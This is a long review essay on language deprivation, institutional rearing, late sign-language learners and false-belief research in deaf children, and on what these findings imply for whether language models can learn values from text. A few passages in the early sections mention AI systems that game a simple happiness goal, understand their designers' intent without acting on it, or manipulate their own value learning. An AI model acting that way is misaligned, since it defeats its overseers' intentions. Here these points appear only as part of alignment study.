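# What studies of language deprivation and institutional rearing imply for learning values from text

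## The question, and how deprivation studies could answer it

Language deprivation means growing up without access to a language the child can perceive and use. Most affected people are deaf children whose hearing families do not sign, but a few are hearing children whom adults kept shut away. Institutional rearing means upbringing in an orphanage or residential nursery, usually with many changing caregivers. Psychologists study both to find out which experiences a child needs from other people, at what age, and how far later care can make up for missing them. Their findings also bear on whether an AI system can acquire social and moral competence from a record of what people say and do, without anyone ever responding to the system.

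A deaf child in a hearing family that does not sign sees people share food, quarrel, apologise and comfort one another, but nobody can tell the child why they do it. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, takes in more language during the first stage of its training than anyone could read in a lifetime, but does so without taking part in anything. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) estimate that a ten-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, and that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 200 billion. Training sets have since become much larger.

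Warstadt and Bowman retell the story of Frederick II, the thirteenth-century Holy Roman Emperor, who had children raised without any human language to find out whether they would know Hebrew, Latin, Greek or their mother's tongue. Repeating this would be unethical, so the evidence comes from accident, neglect and state policy, and in those cases children were usually deprived of several things at once.

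*What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI*, an essay by the journalist John Last in the magazine Noema (January 2024), compares language models with two famous children. Victor of Aveyron, perhaps twelve years old, came out of the woods of southern France in the 1790s without speech. Genie was thirteen when the Los Angeles authorities discovered her in 1970, after near-total isolation since the age of twenty months. Last describes Victor as a mind without language, and a language model as "language, without a mind". The essay is about whether consciousness could develop from language alone, which is a separate question from values, since a conscious being may care nothing for others. The comparison is also inexact. Victor had lacked company, care and teaching as well as speech, so his case cannot isolate the effect of language.

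### Terms

In value learning, an artificial system acquires human values from data instead of having a programmer write them in by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explained why writing them in tends to fail. Any goal simple enough to specify leaves out something people care about, and a very capable system will sacrifice whatever the goal omits. For instance, a system built to maximise visible signs of human happiness would do best by manufacturing cheap animatronic figures that smile.

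Researchers who take up the alternative mostly treat behaviour as the data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, and its method represents each value as a separate component of a reward vector. But people care about far more than their actions can reveal, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) pointed out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so a system has to infer the rest. Text gives the system more evidence, because people write at length about choices they will never face.

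Learning by observation alone means learning from a record of what others say and do, without taking part or getting a response. In contingent interaction, the other person's behaviour depends on what the learner just did. A father who names the dog when his baby points at it is interacting contingently, but a television programme continues unchanged whatever the baby does. *Learning English with Peppa Pig* (2022) reviews the child studies and reports that children learn language much better in conversation than from passively watched video, though they do learn something from video.

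Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The usual measure is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. In the common version, a character puts an object in one place, somebody moves it while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Moral judgement relies on this ability, since whether an injury was an accident or an assault depends on what the person who caused it believed and intended.

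A critical period is a span of development outside which a given experience can no longer produce its normal effect. A sensitive period is a span in which an experience has its largest effect, though later experience still has some. *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004) treats critical periods as a special class of sensitive periods and gives an example of each. If one of a kitten's eyes stays shut during the first months of life, the open eye takes over the circuits in the visual cortex, and restoring sight to both eyes later does not bring back the normal pattern. Young barn owls with altered hearing or vision build a distorted map of where sounds come from, but they can acquire a normal map after the juvenile period if researchers restore their senses and give them sufficiently rich surroundings.

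Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, also distinguish critical from sensitive periods by whether any plasticity remains afterwards. They warn against defining either by age alone, because experience can change when a period opens and closes.

### Knowing what is right, caring about it, and doing it

People often confuse three things when they ask whether a child or a machine has good values. Moral knowledge is the ability to tell what people judge right or wrong, and why. Moral motivation is being moved to act on such judgements. Conduct is what the person or system actually does.

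Philosophers have long disputed how closely the first two are connected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being moved, at least a little, to do it. Externalists hold that the connection depends on a further desire, which most people have and some lack. The two sides argue over the "amoralist", a person who apparently makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Internalists reply that such a person either doesn't really grasp moral concepts or uses the words insincerely, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that the crime was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. Moral knowledge, in the sense used here, includes that criminal's competence, so the distinction between knowledge and motivation holds whichever side is right.

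There is some evidence that people can know what others consider wrong without being guided by it. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes lack of empathy, guiltlessness and dishonesty, and it is associated with criminal behaviour. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants to test whether it is also associated with abnormal moral judgement. Psychopathy correlated only weakly with atypical choices in dilemmas about harming one person to save several (.16) and with less advanced moral reasoning (.10). These correlations account for under 3 per cent and about 1 per cent of the variation between people. Psychopathic people therefore seem, for the most part, to know what others consider wrong.

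This supports the distinction only indirectly. In the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues coded the choice to save the greater number as atypical, although many moral philosophers would defend it. A good answer to a hypothetical case is also weak evidence of understanding. A second analysis, of 4,294 people, found preliminary evidence that psychopathic individuals weigh moral concerns such as harm and fairness differently from others.

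Soares likewise argued that a machine intelligent enough to work out what its designers intended need not act on it, just as people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Designers have to build in the motivation as well as the understanding. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) added a complication that does not arise in learning facts. A system that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to take on new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process.

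How to read a study of deprived children depends on this distinction. A child who explains in an interview why stealing is wrong shows knowledge, while one who hands over half the sweets in a sharing game shows conduct, which could come from concern for the other child, habit, or fear of the experimenter. Motivation is harder to identify, and researchers have to infer it from what someone does across many situations, preferably including some where nobody is checking.

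### What "text alone" describes

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ in the text.

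The model is corrected after each prediction, and the correction depends on what it predicted, but the text stays the same. The next line of a recorded quarrel is the same whether the model predicted an apology or a blow, and nobody in the quarrel reacts to the model. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model meets countless conversations and debates in pretraining but is "never a true participant" in them. Pretraining on text is therefore almost entirely learning by observation.

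Post-training is the later stage, in which developers train the model on example dialogues, feedback or rewards so that it behaves as an assistant. For instance, people may rate the model's answers, and training then makes the kind they rated highly more likely. Such feedback is contingent, because it depends on what the model did, but it is very different from years with the same caregiver. Every assistant that the public uses has been through both stages, so its behaviour, good or bad, cannot show whether observation alone was enough. The fair counterpart to a child who only watched is the model at the end of pretraining.

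Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training matters more for a model's values. Aydin and colleagues believe that pretraining affects a model most deeply and that it may be too late for robust alignment by the time post-training begins. They therefore propose "model raising", which means writing values into the training text from the start.

### From deprived children to a different kind of learner

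Let X stand for some experience that a group of children missed, such as contingent interaction with a steady caregiver. An argument from those children to language models has to establish three claims, and each can be true while the next is false:

1. Lacking X caused the deficit in these children.
2. X is necessary for any human child.
3. X is necessary for a different kind of learner.

To show that lacking a particular experience caused a deficit, researchers need to compare children who differ in that experience and in little else. They can arrange such comparisons with animals. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of each animal's eyes shut at chosen ages and found lasting damage to vision only when the closure fell within the first months of life. Human cases are much messier, as Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin explain. Losing a parent's care is itself severely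 stressful, and stress alters the timing of sensitive periods. Researchers also don't control when the deprivation starts. They don't know exactly which experiences a child needs to develop the higher social abilities, and even if they knew, they could hardly remove those experiences completely.

The best method is to randomly assign children to better care. When researchers can't do this, they compare children who left institutions at different ages. These comparisons suggest that the first two years are a sensitive period for forming a secure attachment to a caregiver, but they are open to selection bias because families may choose the healthier or livelier children first.

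The claim that every child needs X is much stronger, and it requires evidence from children who grew up without X in other circumstances. One clear case of normal development without X refutes it. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* describes a possible case in a Mayan community in southern Mexico, where adults seldom speak directly to children but the children still learn to talk. They may learn from the speech around them. The small amount of directed speech may also be enough, since it comes mostly in the morning, in routines such as mealtimes. The finding is evidence against the view that children need a great deal of directed speech, but it leaves open whether they need some. Deaf homesigners, who invent a gesture system with a hearing family when no sign language is available, offer another test because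 they have company without a shared language.

The step to a different kind of learner is the hardest. Warstadt and Bowman have worked out its logic most carefully, though they reason in the opposite direction, from models to children. They call anything that helps a learner an advantage, whether innate or from the environment. Suppose that learner B has every advantage that learner A has, and that extra advantages never hurt. Then if A succeeds, B will too, and if B fails, A will too. But if A fails, B may still succeed, because it may have an advantage that A lacked.

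A child's failure without X implies that a language model would also fail without X only if the child had every advantage the model has, and no child does. Warstadt and Bowman say models have the advantages of far more text, edited writing, punctuation, numerical precision and a larger working memory, while humans have sensation and movement, interaction with others, tone of voice and probably stronger innate biases. Severe stress also handicapped many institutionalised children and has no obvious counterpart in a model, which further weakens the inference.

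Success is more informative, because if a pretrained model acquires moral knowledge, then a learner with that much text can do so without contingent interaction, regardless of how deprivation affected the children. Moral motivation and conduct would need separate tests.

Conclusions about the timing of learning do not always transfer, even between close evolutionary relatives. Knudsen notes that some songbirds can memorise songs only during a critical period early in life, while closely related species keep learning them throughout life.

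Researchers have previously used evidence about how people learn to predict what machines could learn, with mixed results. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, took up the classroom maxim "You can't learn language from the radio", cited evidence that children need perception as well as speech, and argued that text from the internet would not be enough for machines either. They expected that even a system with endless video would fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued on general grounds that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Today's models answer the frisbee question easily, so the argument from children did badly as a forecast of what models would be able to do. Most of them have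 also seen images and been through post-training, so their success does not prove that text suffices, and philosophers can still dispute whether a correct answer amounts to grasping a meaning.

Experiments on the models themselves can test the third claim more directly. Warstadt and Bowman reported in 2022 that when a model's training text is cut to roughly the amount a child hears, its judgements of which sentences are grammatical fall below human level. They suggested adding images and interaction with other agents before concluding that such learners need innate knowledge of grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on the recorded language input of individual children and concluded that the composition and coverage of the input matter as well as its quantity, though its data were limited to transcribed English speech from a small, selected group of families. Both concern language. A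 comparable experiment on values would withhold X from a model, keep the rest of its training the same, and measure its conduct as well as its answers to moral questions.

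## Isolated children and deaf adults who learned a first language late

Deaf adults who first encountered a sign language at school or later provide better evidence than isolated children do on whether a child who misses language early can ever fully acquire it. Most of these adults had families, food and schooling, and lacked mainly a language they could perceive. Victor of Aveyron and Genie, the children usually cited to show that full acquisition is impossible, were deprived of far more than language, and some other isolated children recovered.

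### Victor and Genie

Victor was somewhere between nine and twelve when he was captured for the last time, in January 1800. People had reported a wild boy in the woods since about 1795. Nobody knows how he came to be there, how long he had lived with a family before that, or whether anyone had talked to him. Jean Marc Gaspard Itard, a young physician in Paris, taught him for five years, while a housekeeper, Madame Guérin, looked after him. Itard trained Victor to tell sounds and shapes apart, and later to match objects with their written names. Victor learned to fetch things when he saw the written word, and to spell *lait* (milk) with cut-out letters, but he never learned to talk.

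Itard also wanted to know whether Victor had a sense of justice. According to his report of 1806, he waited until Victor had done an exercise correctly, then dragged him towards the dark closet he usually used to punish mistakes. Victor fought back and bit his hand. Itard was delighted and took this as proof that the boy could tell a fair punishment from an unfair one. But a boy who expected praise might also bite out of fright when seized, and Itard did not repeat the test. Itard also reported that after Madame Guérin's husband died, Victor set his place at the table as usual, saw that this made her weep, cleared the things away and never set that place again. If these episodes show social understanding, Victor had it with almost no language, but only after years with people who responded to him.

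Genie's father kept her isolated and restrained for years and beat her if she tried to speak. At thirteen she had no appreciable language. From 1971 to mid-1975 she lived with the family of the psychologist David Rigler, while the linguist Susan Curtiss recorded and tested her speech. Genie's vocabulary grew much faster than her grammar. Children normally begin to join two words when they know about 50, but Genie knew about 200 when she began. She then took five months to move beyond two-word utterances, which most children do within four to six weeks. In July 1972 she said "Want go shopping", and in February 1973 "Judy my finger caught door", which Curtiss interpreted as "Judy caught her finger in the door".

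Genie never learned some parts of grammar. Apart from a few memorised phrases, she did not use auxiliary verbs such as "can" or "will". In 1975, when Curtiss asked her to pick the picture that matched "The girl pulls the boy", her answers in a session were either all correct or all wrong, as if she knew that word order mattered but not which order meant what. She seldom acknowledged what people said to her and never learned greetings, but she did want to take part. When the adults at dinner kept using the word "tenant", she said "ten" and held up ten fingers. She tried to lie at least twice, in 1974 and 1975, which suggests some grasp of what other people could be led to believe.

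Genie's case, like Victor's, cannot isolate the effect of missing language. She had also lacked food, affection, play and freedom to move, and beatings had taught her to keep silent. Some researchers suspected a neurological impairment, which may also have held back her language. Eric Lenneberg had proposed in 1967 that the capacity to acquire a first language fades at puberty. Brown and Jones (2014), in *Bringing Back the Child*, report that he declined to join the research on Genie because nobody could separate the effects of the trauma from those of missing language. They also report the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim's view that "feral" children were autistic or disturbed, and that their parents had recently abandoned them for that reason. If so, Victor's silence may have been a cause of his isolation. *Revisiting the Case for 'Feral' Humans* likewise concludes that descriptions of such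 children generally do not allow firm inferences about their language deficits.

### The dispute over Genie's progress

In *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), the linguist Peter Jones challenged the common textbook claim that Genie learned words but could not learn grammar. He compared Curtiss's 1977 book with her later articles. According to the book, Genie's utterances followed strict word order, with rare exceptions like those of other children, and by 1975 she had definitely learned to embed sentences in other sentences. But a 1988 article described Genie's order of subject, verb and object as inconsistent and ungrammatical, and illustrated this with eleven utterances, without dates or context.

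Sampson adds in *There is no language instinct* that Curtiss had no new evidence when she changed her account, and that her book had treated Genie as a counterexample to the claim that nobody can acquire language naturally after puberty.

Jones attributes the change to what happened to Genie after she left the Riglers in June 1975 for a series of foster homes. Some of her carers ill-treated her, and she gradually gave up skills she had gained. In Jones's view, the later articles mistook the effects of this new abuse for a limit on what she could learn.

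Neither Jones nor Sampson is neutral, since Jones co-wrote the fullest account of his own critique and Sampson was arguing a wider case against innate grammar. The 1977 book also gives the other side some support, describing Genie's language as far from normal and her speech as still largely telegraphic, with the small grammatical words and endings left out. Curtiss believed that Genie knew more grammar than she usually used, but it is hard to tell how much of it she had memorised. The safest reading is that Genie learned some grammar after puberty, slowly and incompletely, and was still improving when the good care ended. Her case therefore cannot establish how much grammar a learner of that age can acquire.

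### Isolated children who recovered

Isabelle was about six and a half when authorities in Ohio discovered her in November 1938. Her mother was deaf and did not speak, and the two had spent most of their time together in a dark room, apart from the rest of the family. *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation* (Davis, 1947) describes a child with severe rickets who croaked instead of speaking and was terrified of strangers. She scored at the level of a 19-month-old on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, and specialists at first thought she could not be educated.

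Marie Mason, a speech specialist, and her colleagues began working with Isabelle through pantomime. After a week of intensive work, Isabelle first tried to say a word, and about two months later she was forming sentences. Nine months after that, she could read words and sentences, write, add to ten and retell a story. Seven months later, she had a vocabulary of 1,500 to 2,000 words and was asking complicated questions. By eight and a half she had reached a normal educational level, and at fourteen she had passed the sixth grade in an ordinary school, where her teachers said she joined in like other children. Nobody published a detailed test of her grammar, so subtle gaps could have escaped notice.

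Davis compared Isabelle with Anna, a girl found in Pennsylvania at nearly six. Anna's mother had left her in an attic-like room with barely enough care to survive. Four years after her rescue Anna spoke mainly in phrases, and she died at ten with a mental level of about two and a half. Davis considered that Anna may have had a congenital disability, since her mother had an IQ of 50, or that she may have suffered from never receiving the expert teaching that Isabelle had. Isabelle had also communicated with her mother by gesture, which gave her years of contingent interaction without a conventional language, while Anna had almost no interaction or language.

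Anna had very little language, but she conformed to the group at her school and would try to help other children. The evidence for this considerate behavior is only a line in a school report. By then she had spent several years among people who looked after her.

The Czech twins described in *Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) had a better start, spending their first eleven months in a children's home where records describe their development as normal. Their father later took them into a new household, where for five and a half years their stepmother kept them in an unheated closet or locked in the cellar, beat them, and forbade the other children to talk to them. At seven they could barely walk. They communicated with each other by gesture and could repeat only two or three words at a time, although their reactions showed that they understood some questions they could not answer.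 They did not understand pictures, and a psychologist had to teach them by putting objects beside drawings of the same size and colour.

In the fifteen months from June 1968, the twins' mental age rose by three years. In July 1969 they moved in with two unmarried sisters, to whom they became deeply attached. One twin's IQ rose from 80 at eight years and four months to 95 at eleven, and the other's from 72 to 93. Verbal scores accounted for most of the gain. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since they took the same test four times, but it cannot account for their later lives. Brown and Jones report that the twins had IQs of 114 and 112 at eighteen, and that both were married and had professional careers at thirty.

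Koluchova thought the twins had endured their isolation better than a single child could have. Each twin had a companion who responded to him, as did Isabelle, but Genie had none. The recovered children were also much younger than Genie at rescue, received better care afterwards, and may have been healthier to begin with. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because Anna was rescued at a younger age than Isabelle and still did far worse.

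Davis guessed that the latest age for full recovery was almost certainly below fifteen and might be as low as ten. The cases fit that guess, but they include no isolated child rescued between the ages of seven and thirteen who could test it.

### Late learners of American Sign Language

More than 90 per cent of deaf children are born to hearing parents (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). Many of these families rely on speech training and hearing devices and do not use a sign language. Lipreading gives a child only limited access to speech because many speech movements are out of sight. The child may first encounter a sign language on entering a signing school, or not until adolescence or adulthood. The age at which deaf people gain a usable language therefore varies widely, mostly for reasons other than cruelty or neglect.

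Elissa Newport used this variation in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990) to compare three groups of deaf adults who used American Sign Language (ASL) every day. Native learners had learned it from their deaf parents from birth, early learners had started at school between the ages of four and six, and late learners had started after age twelve. All had used ASL for decades, so lack of practice alone would not explain differences between the groups.

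The groups did about equally well on basic word order but differed in morphology, the way a language builds words from meaningful parts. For example, an ASL verb of motion can combine a handshape for the kind of thing that moves with movements for its path and manner. Native learners handled these parts most consistently, early learners less so, and late learners least. Late learners often used a single fixed sign where a native signer would combine several parts, or used a form correctly sometimes and left it out at other times.

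Newport's "less is more" hypothesis suggested that young children may benefit from their limited memory. A small child who can retain only pieces of a complex sign has to work out what each piece means, while an older learner can store the whole sign and never analyse it. Her results are compatible with this hypothesis, but also with a decline in some ability specific to language.

*Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* found a similar pattern when it compared native signers with people who had started signing in childhood or adolescence. Native signers were more sensitive to errors in verb agreement, verbs whose handshape represents a class of objects, and the facial and head movements that mark grammatical roles. Those who had started in adolescence had particular trouble with negative suffixes, which spread a grammatical pattern over several signed syllables.

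Later work casts doubt on whether word order is always spared. In *When Event Knowledge Overrides Word Order in Sentence Comprehension* (2021), Cheng and Mayberry tested deaf adults who had hardly any language until after childhood and had since used ASL for at least nine years. The participants matched signed sentences to pictures. Native signers and hearing people who had learned ASL as a second language relied on word order, but the late first-language learners tended to choose the more plausible event. *Argument ordering in simple sentences* (2024) also found that the age of first-language acquisition affects how signers order the participants in a simple sentence. The most likely explanation for the difference from Newport's results is that her late learners had more access to some language in childhood, since deaf people who start ASL at the same age can differ greatly in how much language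 they had before.

The plausibility strategy also suggests that these learners had learned enough about events from observation to guess who would probably do what to whom. They relied on that knowledge when they could not work out the grammar, so they would misunderstand sentences that reported something unexpected.

Nielson and Mayberry examined a more basic skill, the production of single signs. The age at which people had acquired ASL affected how they produced real signs but not pseudosigns, which are invented and have no meaning. This suggests that late learners are more likely to differ in how they store or retrieve signs they know than in how well they copy hand movements, since poor copying should have affected pseudosigns too.

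### Late learning and having no first language

Newport's late learners were older when they began ASL, and many had also spent their early years with no fully accessible language. Either could have caused their deficit. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare people who began ASL at the same age but differed in whether they already had a language.

In *First-Language Acquisition After Childhood Differs from Second-Language Acquisition* (1993), Rachel Mayberry asked 36 deaf adults to recall long, complex ASL sentences. Some had been born hearing, acquired English on time, and learned ASL as a second language after becoming deaf in later childhood. They outperformed those who had learned ASL as a first language at the same age. If performance depended only on the age at which people learned ASL, the two groups should have performed alike.

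Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi extended the comparison in *Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure* (2002). They again found that adults who learned ASL late did well if they had spoken a language before losing their hearing, and poorly if they had little early language. In a second experiment, they tested written English. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy performed much like hearing adults who had first spoken another language, and both groups did far better than deaf adults with little early language. The early signers had never heard speech normally, but signing from infancy had still helped them learn a spoken language in its written form, so the benefit of early language does not depend on hearing or on similarity between the two languages.

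These groups were small and not randomly assigned. Early language also comes with early conversation. A deaf child with signing parents not only sees sentences but can ask questions, get answers and have misunderstandings corrected. The comparison shows that age of learning is not the whole cause, but it doesn't show whether the children needed the language itself, a responsive partner, or both. A child who had watched signing for years with nobody responding would be a closer counterpart to a model in pretraining.

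Learning a first language late may affect more than grammar. Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, studied a large sample of deaf children at signing schools and found that early acquisition and age of school entry influenced both syntax and reasoning by analogy. Families who find a signing school early may differ from others in ways that also help a child reason, so this result is weaker evidence of cause than Mayberry's comparison. Late signers have also had difficulty with false-belief tasks, which bear more directly on social understanding.

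Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked deaf adults to judge the grammar of sentences in British Sign Language. The later people had started learning the language, the less accurate they were, but only up to a starting age of about eight. Cormier and colleagues propose that those who started later had acquired English first and used it to learn signing. If so, the change at eight reflects a difference in early language, though it could easily be mistaken for a window for learning that closes at that age.

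### The shape of the age curve

Most of the debate over where such curves bend has been about second languages. Everyone in those studies had learned a first language on time, so the results are not evidence of what happens to someone who had none. They do show how hard it is to distinguish a critical period from a gradual decline.

In *Critical Period Effects in Second Language Learning* (1989), Johnson and Newport asked 46 native speakers of Korean or Chinese to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. They had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39. The correlation between age of arrival and score was −.87 for those who arrived by 15 and −.16 for those who arrived after 17. Johnson and Newport concluded that performance declines with age of arrival until about puberty, and that people who arrive later score low on average and differ from one another for reasons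 other than age of arrival.

In *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (2013), Jan Vanhove objected that researchers in this field often compare correlations when they should compare slopes. A correlation measures how tightly scores cluster around a line, while the slope measures how fast they fall with age, so two groups can have the same slope but very different correlations. Suppose that scores drop by one point per year of age in both groups, and that ages in each group have a standard deviation of four years. If other influences add a standard deviation of two points in the younger group, its correlation is −4/√(16 + 4), or about −.89. If they add a standard deviation of twenty points in the older group, its correlation is −4/√(16 + 400), or about −.20.

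Even the average scores may not show whether the decline is steady or slows at age fifteen. In this invented example, one candidate line falls steadily by one point a year, while the other falls by 1.4 points a year until fifteen and by 0.8 afterwards.

| Age of arrival | Average score | Straight line | Line with a bend at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
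| 20 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| 25 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| 30 | 71 | 70 | 71 |

Both lines come within one point of every average, and the squared errors total four for each. A researcher who drew only the bent line would see a close fit and might report a critical period. A bent line has more adjustable parts, so it can always be made to fit at least as well as a straight one. The useful test is whether it fits better by enough to justify the extra parts. Vanhove applied such a test to two datasets that other researchers had offered as evidence of a critical period, and the predicted bend did not appear reliably in both.

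Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition* (2018), collected answers to an online grammar quiz from about 670,000 people. People who start learning a language late have usually had less practice by any given age, so the researchers modelled the rate of learning separately from the years of experience. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays nearly constant until age 17.4 and then declines.

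Van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022). They argued that the pattern differs between types of learner and that the evidence supports a steady decline more than one sharp break for everyone. The dispute is therefore partly about which learners belong on the same curve, as it was with the British signers. A break at seventeen or eighteen also need not be biological, because many people leave school and change their daily routines at about that age.

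## Deaf adults who watched social life without sharing a language

People who learn a first language late often have lasting gaps in their grammar, and some also have trouble with false-belief tasks. Homesigners, deaf people who never learned a sign language, are a more extreme case. A homesigning adult may have watched relatives work, argue and trick one another for thirty years while nobody could explain what they were thinking. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four such adults in Nicaragua. All four failed both false-belief questions, although they could generally work out what another person saw. The result suggests that people can learn only so much about others' beliefs by watching them, but the sample was very small, and on each question at least half of the hearing adults who took the same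 test also failed.

Homesigners have plenty of contingent interaction, because their relatives respond to their gestures every day. But the relatives do not fully share the gesture system and never use it with each other, so homesigners cannot follow the conversations around them. These adults have therefore missed language, including talk about why people do things. A language model in pretraining, by contrast, learns from text full of such talk, but nobody responds to the model.

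### Deaf children and the false-belief task

The false-belief task grew out of research on chimpanzees. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that a chimpanzee could predict how a person would solve a problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others replied that this was weak evidence of a theory of mind, as Begby (2023) recounts in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* The chimpanzee could have succeeded by working out what it would do itself. A better test needs a character who believes something the test-taker knows is false.

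In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the moved-object version of the false-belief test for children, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. No child aged three to four passed reliably, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. In another version, the child opens a sweets container, finds pencils inside, and has to say what a friend who has not looked inside would expect to find. Researchers usually add control questions, such as where the object really is, to check that the child followed the story.

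*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews about three decades of such tests with deaf children. The work began in 1995, when Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the moved-object task to 26 deaf Australian children with normal non-verbal intelligence and an average age of ten years and seven months. An interpreter told the story in a mixture of signs and clearly mouthed speech, with toys to act it out. Only 35 per cent of the children passed both versions, which hearing children usually pass years earlier. The two children who had deaf, signing parents did well, which suggested that deafness itself was not the cause.

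Peterson and Siegal followed this up in 1999 by giving 59 deaf children three false-belief tasks. Late signers, who came from hearing families, passed 1.44 tasks on average. Native signers, who had another deaf signer at home, passed 2.73. Hearing preschoolers with an average age of four and a half passed 2.52, so the late signers did worse than hearing children half their age. Deaf children who had less severe hearing loss and used speech passed 2.21.

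The deaf groups did not differ reliably in age, non-verbal intelligence or teachers' ratings of their language. This makes it less likely that the late signers misunderstood the questions. But the teachers used a five-point scale, which could easily miss differences in how well a child follows a story, and there were only eleven native signers.

Many deaf children learn to reason about beliefs, but later than others. Meristo and Surian describe a Polish study that followed 270 deaf children for two years and used a harder task, in which the child must work out what one character thinks another believes. At seven and a half, 38 per cent of the deaf children passed, compared with 57 per cent of typically developing children. By nine and a half, the figures were 63 and 81 per cent. The deaf children improved about as fast as the others, so the gap remained.

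### Learning about minds through conversation

Peterson and Siegal explained their results with the conversational account of theory of mind, which holds that children come to understand beliefs largely by talking with other people. A child can see an aunt search an empty drawer, but can't see the belief that made her open it. If someone remarks that she thought her keys were there, the child can connect the search with a belief. Arguments and misunderstandings also teach children that other people see things differently. Hearing parents who do not sign can point and gesture to a deaf child about things in the room, but have much more difficulty discussing a thought or something that happened yesterday.

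Another explanation is that children come to understand false beliefs mainly through grammar. The sentence "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard" can be true even when the chocolate is somewhere else, so a child who has mastered such sentences has a way to represent a false belief without accepting it. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that both vocabulary and comprehension of these sentences predicted how well language-delayed deaf children understood false beliefs, even when the tasks used as few words as possible.

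A training experiment supports both explanations. Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some handled deceptive objects, which look like something they are not, while an adult talked about them from different points of view without using words such as "think". Others practised sentences of the "thinks that" kind and saw no deceptive objects. Both groups improved at false-belief tasks, but children who saw the deceptive objects without the talk did not. Three sessions are very little compared with a childhood of watching people, but the experiment provides causal evidence, which comparisons between deaf and hearing children cannot.

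Conversation also seems to matter after a child has acquired a language. In 2007 Marek Meristo and colleagues tested deaf children in Estonia and Sweden on eight tasks about other people's minds. Native signers at bilingual schools, which taught in both sign language and the spoken language, averaged 6.59 correct answers, about the same as hearing children (6.56). Native signers at Estonian schools that taught through speech and lipreading averaged 4.46, no better than late signers at Estonian bilingual schools (4.44). Both groups of native signers had signed from birth, so early language cannot explain the difference. The children taught through speech and lipreading probably did worse because they could not follow or join in much of the talk at school. But the families were not randomly assigned to schools, and the two native-signing groups had only 11 and 13 children.

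### Four homesigners in Nicaragua

Most of the deaf children in these studies went to school and had at least some access to a language. Gagne and Coppola looked for adults who had had neither. Their four homesigners were between 26 and 35 years old and had at most a year and a half of schooling. They showed no sign of social impairment and had ordinary relationships with family, friends and neighbours.

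The first of two comparison groups consisted of six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children in Nicaragua had mostly lived apart from one another until a centre for special education in Managua expanded in the late 1970s. Nobody there taught them to sign, but they developed a shared system, which younger children who arrived later learned from them and enriched. Researchers call the original group the first cohort. The second comparison group consisted of eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had hardly been to school, mostly because their families were poor or lived too far away.

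Gagne and Coppola began with tasks that did not involve beliefs. In one, the experimenter placed two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and asked what each person could see. Everyone answered correctly. In another, participants looked at a toy truck or a mug on a turntable and chose the picture showing how it looked from the experimenter's side. The three groups did about equally well, although one homesigner and one Spanish speaker mostly chose their own view.

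In a third task, the experimenter used an instant camera to photograph a toy duck on a chair, laid the developing picture face down, and replaced the duck with a truck. When asked what the photograph would show, every participant correctly indicated the duck. This task resembles a false-belief task because the photograph, like a false belief, represents a situation that has since changed. The homesigners could therefore remember an earlier situation and distinguish it from the present one.

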